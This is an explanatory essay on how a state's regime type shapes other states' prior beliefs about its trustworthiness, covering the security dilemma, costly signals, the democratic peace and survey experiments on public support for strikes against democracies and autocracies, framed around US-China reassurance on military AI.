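# Regime type as a prior on a rival's trustworthiness, and what it means for US-China reassurance on AI

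## What a prior about a rival is

Governments form expectations about foreign rivals before those rivals promise anything, based partly on how the rivals choose their leaders. Washington and Beijing have both promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Suppose a democracy and an autocracy make a similar promise about military AI, in identical words, and neither lets outsiders inspect its command systems. An observer in another country believes the democracy and doubts the autocracy. Because the wording is identical, the difference comes from the opinions the observer already held of the two governments.

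Statisticians call this kind of starting belief a prior, and political scientists have adopted the word. Here it means the probability an observer assigns to a rival being trustworthy before seeing a particular signal. The observer in the example might put that probability at 80 percent for the democracy and 30 percent for the autocracy (the figures are invented). An official in the autocracy could easily reverse them. A prior need not be well founded, and its holder may never have put a number on it.

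### Trustworthiness and threat

In this literature, a state is trustworthy if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, and it doesn't depend on how a government treats its own citizens. A government that jails its critics can still prefer keeping an arms agreement to cheating on it.

Two games define the distinction precisely. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) uses both to explain why states that want peace may fail to get it. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters will eat well if everyone stays around a stag, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. A trustworthy state has Stag Hunt preferences, and an untrustworthy state has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences.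 "Defecting" in the table means refusing or breaking cooperation, for instance by arming in secret.

| Preference | Trustworthy state | Untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both cooperate | It defects, the partner cooperates |
| Second | It defects, the partner cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Third | Both defect | Both defect |
| Worst | It cooperates, the partner defects | It cooperates, the partner defects |

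The bottom row is the same for both, so a trustworthy state that expects its partner to defect will defect too, and from outside its conduct looks just like that of a state that always meant to cheat. Jervis lists several reasons why a hunter who wants the stag might still expect a companion to leave: the companion may misunderstand the situation, lose self-control at the sight of a rabbit, or doubt another member of the group. Voicing this suspicion gives the others a reason to leave first. To cooperate, each side therefore has to trust the other and believe that the other trusts it.

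A further difficulty, which the Stag Hunt leaves out, is that leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis points out. A state that is content today may be dissatisfied in ten years, so a prior about a state is partly a forecast of who will govern it. This counts against democracies as well as autocracies, because elections make changes of leadership routine.

Threat perception is broader than a prior about trustworthiness. It is an observer's estimate of how likely another state is to do harm, based on that state's capability as well as its intentions, whereas trustworthiness concerns only intentions. A state can therefore gain capability without seeming more threatening. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other added weapons, because neither expected the other to use them against it. The interwar years also suggest caution about how much regime type explains.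 Jervis observes that France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did throughout that period, although all three countries were democracies for most of it.

Capability also affects how much an observer stands to lose by trusting the wrong state. A country that can survive being cheated can take more risk with a doubtful partner than one that a single surprise attack would destroy. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how much danger the United States could survive, whatever they thought of Soviet intentions. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

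### The security dilemma

The security dilemma limits how far observers can correct a mistaken prior by watching what a rival does. Jervis defines the dilemma as a situation where many of the means by which a state increases its own security decrease the security of others. The steps a state takes for safety look like preparations for attack, and sometimes they would serve equally well for attack.

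His main example is naval. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was indeed aimed at Britain, but Britain could hold Germany's colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel, which Germans knew and the British often overlooked.

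Leaders who do not see the security dilemma take a rival's protests as proof of bad intentions, because they know their own aims are defensive and assume the rival knows this too. At a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a state planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance, and he applied a biblical line to any state that objected: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." On this reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union would have looked the same as an aggressive one, and every complaint from Moscow would have lowered the American prior on Soviet trustworthiness.

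American opinion later shifted. Jervis cites a survey, published in 1975, in which 36 percent of military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only over whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. The Soviet Union was an autocracy at both times, so a prior about a rival can change a lot even when the rival's regime type does not.

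An observer who is sensitive to the dilemma can trust a rival too much. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Jervis concludes that their policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it helped destroy Europe because Germany did not. Trusting too little is also an error, and no general rule establishes which is worse.

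### Reassurance, cheap talk and costly signals

States use both deterrence and reassurance to change a rival's mind, but the two need nearly opposite messages. A state that deters tries to convince its rival that it will stand firm and that the rival would not benefit from challenging it. A state that reassures tries to convince its rival that cooperating is safe because it will not exploit the cooperation. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles and in the same message stressed to Kennedy that Moscow understood it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as reassurance, because Washington had no reason to strike first if no Soviet attack was coming.

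The two aims often conflict. Weapons that deter a rival also alarm it, and a state that seems too eager to cooperate encourages the rival to demand extra concessions before it will do the same. Around 1960, some American analysts even argued that both countries would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. A less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to fear cooperating, though it would also be harder to coerce.

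A reassurance signal is any statement or act meant to convince a rival that the sender will not exploit it. Some of these signals are cheap talk, meaning statements that a state can make and break without penalty. An untrustworthy state will make such a statement as readily as a trustworthy one, so a listener who understands this learns nothing from it. The promise about military AI is close to cheap talk, at least where breaking it brings no penalty. The observer's figures stay at 80 and 30, so the apparent belief in one promise and doubt about the other is just the unchanged prior.

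A costly signal is one that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to send than a trustworthy one, because of what the state would lose or risk by sending it. If a government that plans to cheat would send the signal just as willingly as one that does not, the signal is uninformative, however much the government gives up to send it. Destroying weapons can work as a signal because a state planning conquest gives up more by doing so than a state that only wants to defend itself. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a mathematical theory of reassurance on this idea. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

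That condition can fail because an observer who rewards every friendly act with a friendly act gives hostile states a strong motive to behave well for the time being. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models the observer's choice and tests the argument against British policy before the First World War. In the paper's model, generous reciprocity secures cooperation now but makes it less informative about the future. Holding back makes a friendly act more credible but forgoes the short-term benefits of cooperating with a hostile state. How strong a signal must be also depends on the observer's prior, and a simple formula links the two.

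### Democracies, autocracies and the cases between

From here on, regime type means whether a state is a democracy, whose leaders win and lose office in free elections, or an autocracy, whose leaders do not. Most studies of trust and threat use these two labels, but states vary more than that. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains a classification with four types. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose either the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections. An electoral autocracy holds such elections but lacks the freedoms that would make them meaningful. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy also has individual rights, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

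Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The experts once scored Zambia at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under the 0.5 cut-off, and Zambia then became a "democracy" in the data with hardly any change in its institutions.

The regime label is firmer for China than for the United States. China scores among the lowest in the world on the liberal democracy index in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems. The United States fell on the same index from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its lowest score since 1965, and is now classed as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. Nord and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to weaker checks on the president, and they found the electoral side of American democracy stable so far.

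Other raters differ, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. Freedom House still lists the United States as free, with 81 points out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace wrote in January 2025 that the country was no longer a democracy. Some academics dispute such ratings and others defend them. But a prior depends more on how the observer classifies a country than on how a dataset does, and the two need not change together. An ally may keep treating the United States as a democracy out of habit, and a rival may never have regarded it as one.

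### The democratic peace

The main scholarly reason to expect regime type to matter is the democratic peace, the regularity that democracies rarely if ever go to war with each other. Immanuel Kant predicted something like it in the eighteenth century, and researchers began testing it on historical data in the twentieth. *Democratization and international conflict during and after the third wave* separates versions of the claim that differ greatly in strength. The monadic version holds that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone. The dyadic version, which is the one with a strong empirical record, holds only that they do not go to war with other democracies. A systemic version holds that the whole world grows more peaceful as democracies multiply.

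Scholars have offered several explanations, and they do not all predict the same thing. Carati (2026), in *Democracies at Peace (or War)?*, names several, including institutional restraints, interdependence, and the political culture of liberal leaders.

According to the argument from norms, politicians who settle domestic disputes by bargaining and voting bring that habit to foreign affairs and expect the same of another democracy. They do not expect it of an autocracy, so they drop the habit when dealing with one. This fits well with the dyadic pattern, in which democracies rarely fight each other but do fight autocracies.

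The most familiar explanation for peace between democracies is that their leaders are constrained. A democratic leader needs the consent of a legislature and of voters, who bear the casualties and taxes of war and can remove the leader afterwards. Taken alone, this argument predicts more restraint than democracies have shown. Tomz and Weeks (2013), who used survey experiments in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* to test how voters judge democracies and autocracies, note that voters averse to these burdens should restrain democracies from fighting countries of any regime type. Historically, democracies have shown restraint mainly toward each other.

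A free press and a legal opposition make it harder for a government to prepare an attack in secret or break a promise unnoticed. This openness makes the government's intentions easier for foreigners to read, though it may do little to improve them.

Sceptics argue that shared interests, rather than democracy, may have kept the peace between democracies, which have often been allies and trading partners and mostly stood on the same side in the Cold War. This objection cannot be fully ruled out, because nobody can assign regimes to countries at random. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, therefore asked how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn the association between democracy and peace, which gives any rival explanation a definite standard to meet. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace*, a literature review from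 Stanford's Democracy Action Lab, concludes that the most sophisticated statistical work supports democracy as a primary cause of the peace.

Even on that favourable reading, the finding covers only pairs of democracies, and democracies do fight autocracies. An American can reasonably cite the democratic peace as a reason to trust Canada, but it gives an official in Beijing no reason to trust Washington.

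### Why an autocracy may fear a democracy

The official in Beijing may also have a positive reason for distrust, since a democracy may want to change an autocracy's regime. Jervis describes an early form of this fear in Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Revolutions abroad, whether democratic or nationalist, could encourage groups inside Austria to rise against the existing order. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. Britain, an island with a stable political system, had no such worry, and its leaders rejected the claim. One nineteenth-century empire is weak evidence about autocracies in general, but a regime in any period could fear that revolutions abroad will encourage revolt at home.

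The fear depends as much on what a state could lose as on how likely its rival is to betray it. Jervis notes that the worst result of misplaced trust is the loss of sovereignty, and that this loss is easier to bear when the two states have compatible ideologies. An autocracy's rulers might lose power altogether if they lost to a democracy. They could therefore rate a democracy and a fellow autocracy as equally trustworthy and still demand far more assurance from the democracy.

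Belief in the democratic peace can add to the same fear. Democracy Action Lab describes the theory as a catalyst for investment in promoting democracy abroad as a way to secure peace. Such programmes create the same security dilemma as warships. A democratic government may sincerely believe the programmes make everyone safer, but they look like an attack to the rulers whose system they would replace.

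### Belief, accuracy and effect

Arguments about regime type and trust often conflate questions that need different evidence. One is whether people hold a lower prior about autocracies. Surveys, experiments and the records of past governments can answer that, for Chinese observers of the United States as well as for American observers of China. Another is whether the prior is accurate, which depends on how states have behaved. A widespread belief can still be wrong, and a belief that is right about most autocracies can be wrong about a particular one.

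Regime type can affect how much an observer trusts a rival at the outset, and it can separately affect how much weight the observer gives the rival's signals. An observer who doubts an autocracy's promise about military AI may simply have trusted the autocracy less to begin with, in which case more evidence of good intentions could be enough. Or the observer may think the promise itself is worth less coming from an autocracy, because no opposition party or free press would expose a breach. That observer needs some way to check whether the autocracy is keeping its promise.

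## How regime labels change public judgments of threat

The best evidence on whether people start out trusting autocracies less than democracies comes from survey experiments, which can isolate the effect of regime type in a way that historical records cannot. Respondents read a short scenario about another country, and researchers randomly vary part of the text. For example, half might read that the country is a democracy and half that it is not. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in other ways, so a sizeable difference in their answers most likely comes from the text.

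Political scientists have run experiments on this question since the early 1990s. *The microfoundations of normative democratic peace theory* (Bakker 2020) reviews the early work. Mintz and Geva (1993), Rousseau (2005), and Johns and Davies (2012) described the opponent to participants as having either a dictator or an elected president or government. Participants in democracies were more willing to attack the dictator's country. But the word "dictator" suggests cruelty as well as a lack of elections, and these experiments could not easily separate the two.

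### A country building a bomb

Tomz and Weeks used plainer labels and also measured the beliefs behind people's answers. They ran their experiments in public opinion polls of 762 people in the United Kingdom and 1,273 in the United States. Everyone read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months. It had refused all requests to stop, and its motives were unclear. Respondents learned whether the country was a democracy, then said whether they would favour a military strike on its nuclear sites.

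Tomz and Weeks varied other facts about the country independently of its regime. They said whether it was an ally and, depending on the survey, whether it traded a lot or a little with the respondent's country or had stronger or weaker armed forces. Democracies and autocracies in the experiment were therefore equally likely to be allies. Without these details, someone who read "democracy" could have pictured a friendly trading partner and answered with that friendship in mind.

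In the United Kingdom, 34.2 percent of respondents supported a strike against an autocracy and 20.9 percent supported one against a democracy, a gap of 13.3 points. The gap in the United States was about 11.5 points. Tomz and Weeks also interviewed American respondents a second time and switched the regime, so that a person who had first read about an autocracy now read about a democracy. Comparing people with themselves removes any accidental difference between the two groups, but respondents could notice the switch and guess what the researchers want. That can't explain the British gap, because British respondents were interviewed only once.

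The regime label did not change most people's views on the strike. Nearly two-thirds of the British respondents who read about an autocracy still did not support attacking it. The gap between regime types was a net shift of about one person in eight, which is a large effect for a single fact about a country.

### What people expected the country to do with it

Tomz and Weeks asked respondents what they thought the country would do. The regime label hardly changed whether respondents expected the country to build a bomb, but they thought a democracy would be less likely to threaten other countries with the bomb or use it.

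This difference is the closest the experiment comes to measuring a prior about trustworthiness. Respondents expected both kinds of country to be about equally capable, so they were judging intentions when they found the autocracy more threatening. Perceived threat is an imperfect measure of trustworthiness, though, because a state that would never launch a nuclear attack might still cheat on an arms agreement.

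Morality also mattered, as respondents were more likely to consider a strike morally wrong when the target was a democracy. A person can hold this view without trusting the democracy more than the autocracy, since they might expect both to misuse the bomb and still object to attacking an elected government.

People expected similar losses from a strike, and a similar chance that it would fail, in both versions. If people avoided fighting democracies because they expected them to be tougher opponents, they should have expected greater losses when the target was labeled a democracy.

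To estimate how much each belief contributed to the gap in support for a strike, Tomz and Weeks combined the label's effect on that belief with the belief's link to support. They concluded that the label worked mainly by changing beliefs about threat and morality. This estimate is less secure than the gap itself because they could randomise the label but not the beliefs. People who see a country as dangerous may also be more hawkish in general, so part of the apparent effect of perceived threat could be due to hawkishness.

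### Seven democracies

Britain and the United States are both rich, long-established democracies with a habit of military intervention, so their citizens might be unusual. About a decade after the original paper, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, including Weeks, repeated the nuclear scenario in seven democracies in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*. They chose economically powerful countries from different regions and recruited about 3,000 people in each through the same online platform. They told every respondent that the country building the bomb was not an ally and traded little with the respondent's country, and varied only the regime.

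Respondents rated their support for a strike from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked about joining an international military mission against the weapons programme, in case people in countries with weak armed forces rejected a strike by their own military regardless of the target. The table uses figures from *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* to show how much lower or higher the average answer was when the target was a democracy.

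| Country | Strike by own military | Joint international mission |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| Germany | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| United States | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Brazil | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Japan | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Nigeria | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| India | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| All seven | −0.18 | |

Support for a strike was lower when the target was a democracy in all seven countries, though chance could easily explain the difference in India and might explain the one in Nigeria. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues describe this as a high level of generalizability. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but its size varied a lot. They estimate that 83 percent of the variation between the seven results came from real differences between the samples and the rest from sampling error.

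The effect is also modest, averaging 0.18 points, or about an eighth of the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their mean). On the same scale, the effect was 0.40 in the original American survey and 0.24 in the new one, a gap that chance could just explain. The 0.24 figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how much the label matters today, since it comes from more than twice as many people.

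India is the most instructive case because the researchers investigated why the label had so little effect there. Over 85 percent of Indian respondents called the scenario plausible, so disbelief does not explain the result. High support for a strike does not explain it either, since average support was even higher in Israel, where the label had its largest effect. Indian respondents paid less attention than the others, but when the researchers removed those who had failed attention checks in the other experiments, the effect grew only to −0.03.

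Two explanations remain for the Indian result. Most Indian respondents had Pakistan or China in mind whichever version they read, and someone thinking of Pakistan may want to strike whatever the label. Indians may also have learned from experience to discount the label, because observers have at times classed Pakistan as a democracy and the conflict has continued. The researchers could not test this. They also point out that Israelis and Japanese were even more likely to think of one country, Iran and North Korea respectively, and the label still affected them. Picturing a known enemy therefore does not always cancel the label's effect, but it may have done so in India.

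### The same question in China

All seven countries are democracies, so these results cannot show whether people in an autocracy react to the label in the same way. According to the argument from norms, the restraint comes from habits that people learn by living in a democracy, so people in an autocracy should react differently.

Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, tested this prediction with a Chinese version of the nuclear scenario. Respondents read that the country's missiles would be able to reach China, and said whether the Chinese military should join an attack on that country's nuclear sites. As in the American survey, regime, alliance and trade varied independently. The sample somewhat overrepresented northerners and men but otherwise covered a broad range of the Chinese public.

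Support for an attack was 32.9 percent when the target was a democracy and 38.8 percent when it was not. This 5.9-point gap was in the same direction as the American one but about half the size. It was slightly larger than the effect of being China's ally, which lowered support from 38.5 to 33.3 percent. Trade made almost no difference.

One objection is that Chinese respondents may understand "democracy" differently from Westerners. Almost every government claims to be democratic, and a respondent who considers China a democracy might take the label to mean a country like their own. Bell and Quek therefore looked at respondents with more exposure to the outside world. The gap was 5.8 points among those who spoke a foreign language, nearly the same as in the whole sample, and only 1.2 points among those who had travelled abroad in the past year. If a Western idea of democracy were producing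 the result, the gap should have been clearly larger in these groups. The test is indirect, since travelling abroad does not prove that someone has adopted a foreign definition.

A different team reached a more sceptical conclusion from an experiment run in 2013 with 4,214 respondents in Brazil and 5,744 in China, followed by a second Chinese sample of 2,500 in 2015. Their scenario also involved a nuclear programme, but in it an imaginary "Country A" was considering an attack on "Country B". The researchers didn't mention China in the scenario, partly because Chinese survey firms hesitate to ask about the country's own security policy. They varied Country B's regime and whether the United Nations had authorised the attack.

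The researchers added a UN decision for or against force because respondents might treat "democracy" as a code word for a country in good standing. The UN decision indicates a country's standing more directly, so any remaining effect of the label is more likely to concern the regime. In Brazil, support for attacking a democracy was 7.7 percentage points lower than for attacking a non-democracy. In both Chinese samples it was only about 2.8 points lower, roughly 50 percent versus 53. The Chinese gap was borderline statistically significant in the larger sample and not significant in the smaller one. When attacks with and without UN approval were analyzed separately, none of the Chinese gaps was significant. UN approval had a larger effect than the label in both countries, raising Chinese support by 8 to 14 points.

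Bakker used a quite different scenario, in which 745 students (226 in the United States, 242 in Russia and 277 in China) imagined advising the government of "My Country" in a dispute with "Other Country" over uranium fields that both had some right to. Bakker avoided the words "democracy" and "autocracy" because they carry strong associations, and instead described how Other Country's political system worked. Bakker also varied whether Other Country invaded the disputed area and whether it relied on diplomacy or military pressure.

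Whether the opponent was a democracy made no detectable difference to the students' willingness to attack in any of the three countries. Military pressure raised the average from 2.82 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale. The strongest predictor was how hawkish the students were in general. American students were the most willing to attack, with an average of 3.69, compared with 2.67 in Russia and 2.70 in China.

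### Why the results conflict

The three experiments differ in several ways that could have changed the size of the effect.

| | Who would attack | How respondents learned the regime | Difference among Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and Quek | China | A label, plus a statement that the regime was likely to last | 5.9 points |
| Brazil and China experiment | "Country A" | A label that differed by one word | About 2.8 points |
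| Bakker | "My Country" | A description of political practices, with no label | None detected |

The effect was largest in the experiment that gave the strongest information about the regime. Bell and Quek's respondents learned that the democracy showed every sign of remaining one, or that the non-democracy showed no sign of becoming one. Unlike a bare label, this information addresses the worry about who will govern the country once it has the bomb. In the Brazil and China experiment, only one word changed, and a hurried reader could miss it. Bakker's students noticed the difference between the two political systems, but they rated the democratic one only 4.48 out of 7 on how democratic it was, barely above the middle of the scale. With only three experiments, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

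UN approval may explain some of the rest. Bell and Quek's scenario did not mention the United Nations, so the fairest comparison is with respondents who read that the UN had *not* authorised the attack. Among them, the Chinese gap was about 4 points in the larger sample and 5 in the smaller, close to Bell and Quek's figure. Among respondents who read that the UN had authorised it, the gap was about 2 points in the larger sample and zero in the smaller. The researchers did not find that these gaps differed significantly, so this explanation is a guess. It is plausible because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can veto any authorisation, so a Chinese respondent who reads that the UN has approved an attack can infer that Beijing at least did not object.

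The results also disagree less than the researchers' conclusions suggest. The margin of error in the smaller Chinese sample runs from a gap of 7.2 points to one of 1.6 points in the opposite direction, which includes Bell and Quek's figure of 5.9. The margin in the larger sample ends just below that figure, at 5.6, but Bell and Quek's figure has its own margin of error. An effect of 3 to 5 points would fit all of these results fairly well. A statistically insignificant result often means only that the sample was too small to detect a modest effect, particularly after researchers have split it into four groups.

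The same caution applies even more to Bakker's experiment, which could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Bassan-Nygate and colleagues found among Americans. That effect would be about a third of a point on Bakker's seven-point scale. About 113 American students read each version of the regime description, so the two groups would have had to differ by nearly half a point for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment had a better chance of detecting the effect across all three countries combined.

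Bakker attributes the difference from earlier work mainly to design. In most earlier scenarios the opponent was already an aggressor or was building a bomb, and respondents may have been reacting to that danger. This is a reasonable criticism of what those scenarios measure, but the danger alone cannot explain why responses differed by regime label, because respondents faced the same bomb under both labels. Bakker's choice to describe practices instead of naming regimes is a more likely explanation. If people react to the word "democracy" but not to a neutral description of elections and rights, then the earlier experiments partly measured what people associate with the word.

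Regime type may also have mattered less in the uranium scenario because Bakker's students read how the opponent was behaving in the dispute. A prior matters most when an observer has no other evidence, and direct evidence of military pressure could have displaced it. Respondents in the nuclear scenario knew little about the country's intentions, so they had to guess from its type of government.

The use of students is a less convincing explanation. In Bell and Quek's survey, respondents under 25 showed a gap of 5.5 points, about the same as the gap among older respondents. People with advanced degrees showed the largest gap of any educational group, although there were few of them.

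### What this does to the argument from norms

If Bell and Quek are right, people who did not grow up in a democracy can still be reluctant to attack one. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* concludes that scholars must rethink how public opinion could cause the democratic peace. An attitude shared by democracies and autocracies cannot, on its own, explain why they behave differently.

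Citizens everywhere may prefer not to fight a democracy, but public opinion could still matter if only democratic leaders have to follow it. The explanation would then rest on institutions, and shared norms among citizens would explain little. The results from Brazil and China fit the argument from norms better, since the label had nearly three times as much effect on Brazilians as on Chinese. But the two countries differ in many ways besides regime type, so the comparison cannot settle the question, as the researchers acknowledge.

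Bakker tested the argument more directly by measuring norms such as tolerance, trust and a belief in free choice. On a seven-point scale, the American students averaged 5.14, the Chinese 5.00 and the Russians 4.78. Americans were further ahead in the World Values Survey, which uses representative samples and a ten-point scale, at 6.16 against 5.27 for China and 5.00 for Russia. Americans therefore hold these norms more strongly, but Chinese and Russian citizens hold them too. The students' norms did not predict their willingness to attack, and the opponent's regime did not matter more to students who held the norms more strongly.

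Bakker's earlier experiment in China and the Netherlands, *Do liberal norms matter?*, had reached a similar result. Dutch participants scored higher on liberal norms, but in both countries perceived threat affected support for war and liberal norms did not. The opponent's regime influenced Dutch participants when Bakker analyzed it alone, but not once the analysis also included threat and hawkishness. Bakker counts this against democratic peace theory. The result would also fit Tomz and Weeks's argument that the regime label works by changing how threatening a country seems, since holding perceived threat constant would then remove the label's effect.

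One finding supports a role for norms. Across the seven democracies, the label had more effect on people who expressed stronger support for democratic norms. With each additional point on a five-point scale of such support, the drop in support for striking a democracy grew by 0.13 points, which is large compared with the average effect of 0.18. These norms were not randomly assigned, so something else about the people who hold them could be responsible. The sample was about 21,000 people, which may explain why a classroom experiment with 745 did not detect a similar effect.

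These findings are consistent with each other if people treat the label mainly as information about how a country is likely to behave. People in many countries may have learned from history or the news to associate democracies with less dangerous behaviour, and they can use that association whether or not they live in a democracy. Those who value democracy most may rely on the association most. The Chinese evidence for this explanation is weaker than the Western evidence, because we cannot tell from lower support for a strike whether respondents found the democracy less threatening or the attack less justified.

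Bell and Quek's result is also relevant to the suggestion that autocracies especially fear democracies. Ordinary Chinese respondents were no keener to attack an unnamed democracy than an unnamed autocracy, which suggests they did not see the democracy as more dangerous. Their rulers, who have more to lose, could still see it as the greater threat.

### What a question about a strike can measure

Support for a strike is an imperfect measure of distrust because it depends heavily on attitudes toward using force in general. On the five-point scale, average support was 3.99 in Israel and 2.33 in Japan, a gap about nine times the average effect of the label. This gap doesn't show that Japanese respondents have far more trust in countries that build nuclear weapons in secret, since they may distrust such a country deeply and still oppose attacking it. Comparing the two versions within one country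 avoids most of this problem, but still mixes distrust with moral objections to attacking a democracy.

The experiments also lack a neutral version in which respondents learn nothing about the regime, so they can't show whether the gap between democracies and autocracies arises because "democracy" reassures people or because "not a democracy" alarms them. After comparing Dutch and Chinese participants, Bakker concluded that the Dutch were not especially peaceful towards democracies but were more willing to attack autocracies. The distinction matters somewhat for a government that wants to reassure a rival, because its regime label may create distrust or may only fail to reduce it.

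A more basic limit is that the countries had no names. Political scientists left them out to keep respondents' opinions of real countries from affecting the answers, although the regime label may still lead people to guess at other things, including the race of the country's population. Because an unnamed country has no history, its regime makes up a large share of what respondents know about it. Americans thinking about China, or Chinese citizens thinking about the United States, have years of news, official statements and past disputes to draw on, so the label could have a much smaller effect. That effect could also be hard to see, because regime type may already have shaped how people interpreted that history.

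## What people infer from the regime label

People's reluctance to attack an unnamed democracy could come from other things they assume about it, such as wealth or friendship with their own country, rather than its elections. If the label works only by suggesting such facts, it can't change what Americans think of China, because they already know that China is not an ally.

### Facts the scenario never mentioned

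Even when two groups of respondents are alike, they can imagine different countries. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, therefore also require the two versions of a scenario to be information equivalent, meaning that they leave respondents with the same beliefs about every background feature of the country. A difference in answers reflects beliefs about the regime alone only if this condition holds.

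Dafoe and colleagues expected many scenarios to fail this condition. They assumed that people know roughly which traits go together in the real world, and that when people learn one trait, they revise their beliefs about the others. Democracies are more likely than autocracies to be in Europe, so reading that a country is a democracy should make people think it is more likely to be European. By this reasoning, trade, geography and culture, which already complicate the historical evidence for the democratic peace, should complicate experiments in the same way.

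To test whether the two versions of the nuclear scenario were equivalent apart from the regime label, researchers gave it to 3,080 Americans in July 2015 and added placebo questions about traits that the label should not affect if they were. The questions covered the country's region, wealth, religion, race, oil reserves and military spending, and its alliance, trade, investment and joint military exercises with the United States. Respondents described the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that they would not treat its wealth, for example, as a result of its democracy.

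In the simplest version of the scenario, the label changed the answers to all of these questions. Respondents who read "democracy" thought the country was more likely to be rich, Christian and mostly white, and less likely to have large oil reserves. They also thought it was more likely to be an ally and trading partner of the United States. The difference was smallest for military spending, which has no clear link to regime type in the real world.

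Dafoe and colleagues then tried to remove these differences. Asking respondents to treat the scenario as general rather than as a description of a real country had little effect. Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength, as the original nuclear experiment had done, narrowed the differences on those and closely related points. Large differences remained on wealth, religion, race, region and oil.

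The approach that worked best was a story in which chance decided the country's regime. Respondents read about a fragile democracy with a popular president, whose death would probably lead to a military coup. A disgruntled officer shot at the president. In one version the bullet hit the president's head and the army took over, and in the other it hit the shoulder and the democracy survived. Because the country was the same in both versions until the shot, readers had no reason to infer its religion or whether it had oil from the regime it ended up with.

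If the label had worked only by suggesting such traits, its effect on support for a strike should have shrunk in this version. Instead, the effect was slightly larger than in the others. This is good evidence that regime type matters in its own right. But the autocracy in the story is a two-year-old military dictatorship that began with a murder, and respondents may have found that more alarming than autocracy in general.

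### Does "democracy" suggest a white country?

Researchers dispute the role of one trait in the placebo questions, a country's racial makeup. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that the word "democracy" leads Americans to assume a mostly white population, and that this assumption explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. They expected the pattern to be strongest among people high in ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own group is culturally superior.

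They tested the argument with two American surveys in 2022. Both used the nuclear scenario, and every respondent read that the country was mostly Christian, was not an ally and traded little with the United States. Some respondents also learned the race of its population. The table shows how much less respondents supported a strike, on average, when the country was a democracy.

| What respondents read about the population | First survey (1,626 people) | Second survey (2,659 people) |
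|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Mostly white | −0.31 | not included |
| Mostly non-white | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Rathbun and colleagues interpret the table to mean that respondents had already assumed the country was white, so telling them this changed nothing. In their view, telling respondents it was non-white corrected that assumption and so weakened the effect of democracy. Chance could easily explain the drop in the first survey, and they suspected that survey was too small. In the second survey, the effect of democracy was 45.1 percent smaller for non-white countries.

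The split by ethnocentrism was sharper. In the first survey, describing the country as a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.52 points among people above the median on ethnocentrism and by only 0.09 among the rest. Among the more ethnocentric half, describing the country as non-white removed the effect. Rathbun and colleagues also reanalysed the original American nuclear experiment and an earlier British one, and again found that more ethnocentric respondents reacted more strongly to regime type.

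They also looked for the association in ordinary English using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer model assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match, words about democracy scored 0.389 with "white", "western", "caucasian" and "european", and −0.003 with the same four words preceded by "non-".

### Testing each link

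Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, went back to the same data and concluded that none of it supports the racial explanation. They split the effect of democracy into two paths:

total effect = α × β + γ

Here α is how much the word "democracy" raises the belief that a country is mostly white, and β is how much that belief changes support for a strike. Their product is the part of democracy's effect on support that runs through race, and γ is the rest. If either α or β is zero, none of the effect runs through race.

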